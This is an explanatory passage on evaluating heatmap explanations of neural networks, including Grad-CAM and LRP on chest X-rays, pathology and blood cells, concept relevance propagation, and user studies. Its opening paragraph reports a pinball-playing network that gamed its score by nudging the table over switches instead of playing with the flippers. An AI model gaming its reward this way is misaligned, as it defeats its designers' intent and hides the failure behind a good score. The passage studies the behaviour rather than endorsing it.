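Fine detail was more useful in a study of a network that had learned to play a pinball video game. The LRP maps highlighted the few pixels that showed high-scoring switches, but not the flippers. When Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games, they saw that the network nudged the table to roll the ball over a switch repeatedly, without using the flippers. The switches and flippers are small, so a coarse map could easily have blurred them into their surroundings.

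### Agreement with radiologists

Heatmaps have done less well on chest X-rays. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM and LRP but not guided backpropagation. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well experts agree. The researchers measured how much each heatmap overlapped the reference outline and how often the heatmap's highest point fell inside it (the hit rate).

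Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally came closest to the reference outlines, but its overlap with them was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

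Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. LRP generally localized findings less well than Grad-CAM on the same network, even though a finer map should help with such findings. This may be partly because the overlap measure favours solid shapes. If a radiologist's outline encloses 100 pixels, a fine map that marks 30 pixels along the inside edge scores 30/100, or 0.3. A blob of 200 pixels that covers the whole outlined area and 100 pixels outside it scores 100/200, or 0.5.

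Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor agreement may come from the network instead of the heatmap. For example, a network might recognize a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. As in the watermark example, a faithful heatmap would then mark the tube and miss the area that the radiologist outlined. Digitally removing the tube and checking whether the score falls would show which explanation is right.

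The network recognized medical devices, such as tubes and wires, very well, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have used other signs that usually accompany a device, or Grad-CAM may have missed the evidence the network used, and the agreement score can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) also tested whether heatmaps depend on the network's weights and how consistent they are. All eight methods failed at least one criterion. Five failed the weight-randomization test on one dataset but only two on the other, so a method's result may not carry over to another setting. For locating abnormalities, the paper sensibly recommends networks trained to detect or outline them, but a separate detection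 network can't show what evidence a classifier used.

Other comparisons with doctors were more favourable. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM maps against the gaze of five radiologists. On one measure, the maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. But the comparison did not separate the maps by class, so it provides little information about the evidence for a particular diagnosis.

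Clinicians who reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, judged that 95% matched the expected abnormality at least partly. This test is much easier to pass than one measuring overlap with an independently drawn outline, because a partial match counts as a success. The maps came only from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review can't show whether they help people notice the network's mistakes.

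### Warning of errors at a new hospital

Networks often do worse on images from hospitals that weren't in their training data, and a heatmap might help doctors notice this. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both networks on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam, with 303,768 decisions per network. For 520 findings that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

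They then tested whether heatmaps could warn of wrong predictions. For each map, they computed its "enrichment":

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap's total value, $E$ is 1.6. A map with the same value everywhere gives 1. If wrong predictions came from evidence outside the chest more often than correct ones did, their $E$ should be lower.

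Enrichment hardly helped to detect the network's errors. Chapagai and colleagues first built an error detector from the network's confidence and the consistency of its answers when the image changed slightly. Adding enrichment never improved the detector's area under the curve by more than 0.011. At the Vietnamese hospitals, 56.6% of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by enrichment raised the share of false alarms slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

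The same Grad-CAM maps passed a randomization test. Randomizing the weights of DenseNet-121's classification layer produced maps whose correlation with the originals was only 0.03. A heatmap can therefore depend strongly on a network's weights and still barely help detect the network's errors.

The study did not test LRP or guided backpropagation, and enrichment does not measure where the heatmap falls within the chest. A finer map might help if it could distinguish a lesion from a nearby rib or tube. Testing this would require a measure that accounts for that difference.

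### Prostate tissue and blood cells

Some medical studies have compared LRP with Grad-CAM or similar methods. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster alternative to occlusion for explaining a prostate cancer classifier. Occlusion took about 27 minutes for one slide, compared with 3 minutes for LRP, 2.2 for HiResCAM and 1 for CAM. They also tested Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the feature maps differently, but not ordinary Grad-CAM.

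The result for CAM nevertheless applies to Grad-CAM because of the network's design. It takes the maximum of each of its last feature maps and multiplies it by a weight $w_k$:

$$S = b + \sum_k w_k \max_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

The gradient for feature map $k$ is $w_k$ at the cell with the maximum and zero at the other cells, so its average is $w_k/Z$. Grad-CAM therefore produces the CAM map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero.

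In the study's overall assessment, the CAM-type methods did better than LRP. They scored higher on ROAD, the pixel-removal test, and their maps agreed better with the pathologists' outlines and with the occlusion maps. The ROAD result could partly reflect the test's bias towards smooth maps. Coarse maps may also agree better with occlusion maps because occlusion covers whole regions at a time.

Smoothness doesn't explain the result of the comparison with the pathologists' outlines as easily. That comparison measured the share of each heatmap inside the outline, so a scattered map could score perfectly if it stayed inside. The result counts against the version of LRP that Krebs and colleagues used, at least for locating tumours. They had replaced the γ rule with the αβ rule to get sharper-looking maps, and another combination of rules might have done better.

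Heatmap methods with the same grid can highlight different features. When a pathologist reviewed CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps, CAM was more sensitive to densely packed nuclei and also detected patterns of healthy tissue. HiResCAM was more sensitive to single chains of nuclei and to enlarged nuclei with a pale halo, but it marked many more areas incorrectly. Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM, which reduced the time needed for all 87 images from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

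For images of blood cells, the best method depended on the dataset. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM and LRP with two methods that add noise to find out which information a network needs. The networks identified types of leukaemia from many images of a patient's cells. Grad-CAM did best on a dataset of 106 patients, both in ROAR and in tests that inserted or deleted pixels. On a dataset of 242 patients, LRP was one of the two best methods in both kinds of test.

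Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background at the edge of an image instead of the white blood cell in the middle. Sadafi and colleagues regard this as a failure because accuracy fell considerably when they removed the white blood cell and retrained the network. But the retrained network may rely on different evidence from the original, as with ROAR in general. Covering the background and checking the original network's score would test the Grad-CAM map more directly.

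### Showing what the network recognized

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a bird's head, the network may have used the colour of a stripe, the shape of the eye or both. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) address this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* by splitting an LRP heatmap into separate heatmaps for individual feature maps inside the network.

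Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs the LRP backward pass but lets relevance through only at a chosen set of neurons $\theta$ in one layer:

$$R_i(\theta) = \sum_{j \in \theta} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

For example, the LRP-0 map for the earlier two-input network was (6, −4). Letting relevance through only at $h_1$ gives (4, −1), and only at $h_2$ gives (2, −3). These two maps add up to the original, so CRP shows how much each hidden neuron contributed to it.

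Achtibat and colleagues interpret a feature map by finding the images in which it received the most relevance for a class. They prefer relevance to activation because a feature map can respond strongly to an image without affecting the prediction. For a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) separated this evidence into a red spot and black eyes, and showed that the dotted plumage on the body contributed more than either. People still have to name these features from the example images, and may misinterpret them.

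CRP also helped to find a small, unwanted cue. In a photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band that contained a watermark. The feature maps behind this highlight responded to thin white strokes. A search for other images where one of these maps mattered to the prediction revealed similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye, in classes including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". The same feature map also helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it entirely could harm correct predictions.

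Achtibat and colleagues tested the watermark's influence by switching off the 20 feature maps that responded to it most, one after another. The watermark had helped the network recognize the safe but was not necessary. From the heatmap alone, a reader could easily have concluded that the prediction depended on the watermark.

CRP doesn't correct flaws in the propagation rules. If the layers below the chosen feature maps use the z+ rule, the heatmaps for two features at the same location may still look much alike. The example images can then help tell the features apart, but they don't make the pixel-level pattern more accurate.

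### What people learn from the maps

For a controlled user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. They asked 25 participants for each of five explanation methods to decide whether the border had affected a prediction. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
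|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM came second overall, ahead of ordinary LRP. Participants using Grad-CAM often recognized when the border mattered, but did little better than chance when it didn't. Those using integrated gradients were close to chance in both cases, yet reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Participants rated the detailed maps from integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest, and those from CRP as the least clear.

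A thick border is easy to show on a coarse map, so Grad-CAM might do much worse with a cue as small as the 5 × 5 square. The CRP group also saw example images, so its better results don't show that finer maps help people. But the study shows that a map can look clear and inspire confidence without helping people understand the network.

The participants also knew in advance which cue to look for, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. Finding a cue that nobody suspects is likely to be harder. The people who inspected the aeroplane heatmaps missed the padding even though the network relied on it.

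A heatmap may not protect a model's users from its flaws, even when a flaw affects many predictions. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which clinicians worked with a systematically biased model. Showing them explanations did not offset the harm the model did to their decisions.
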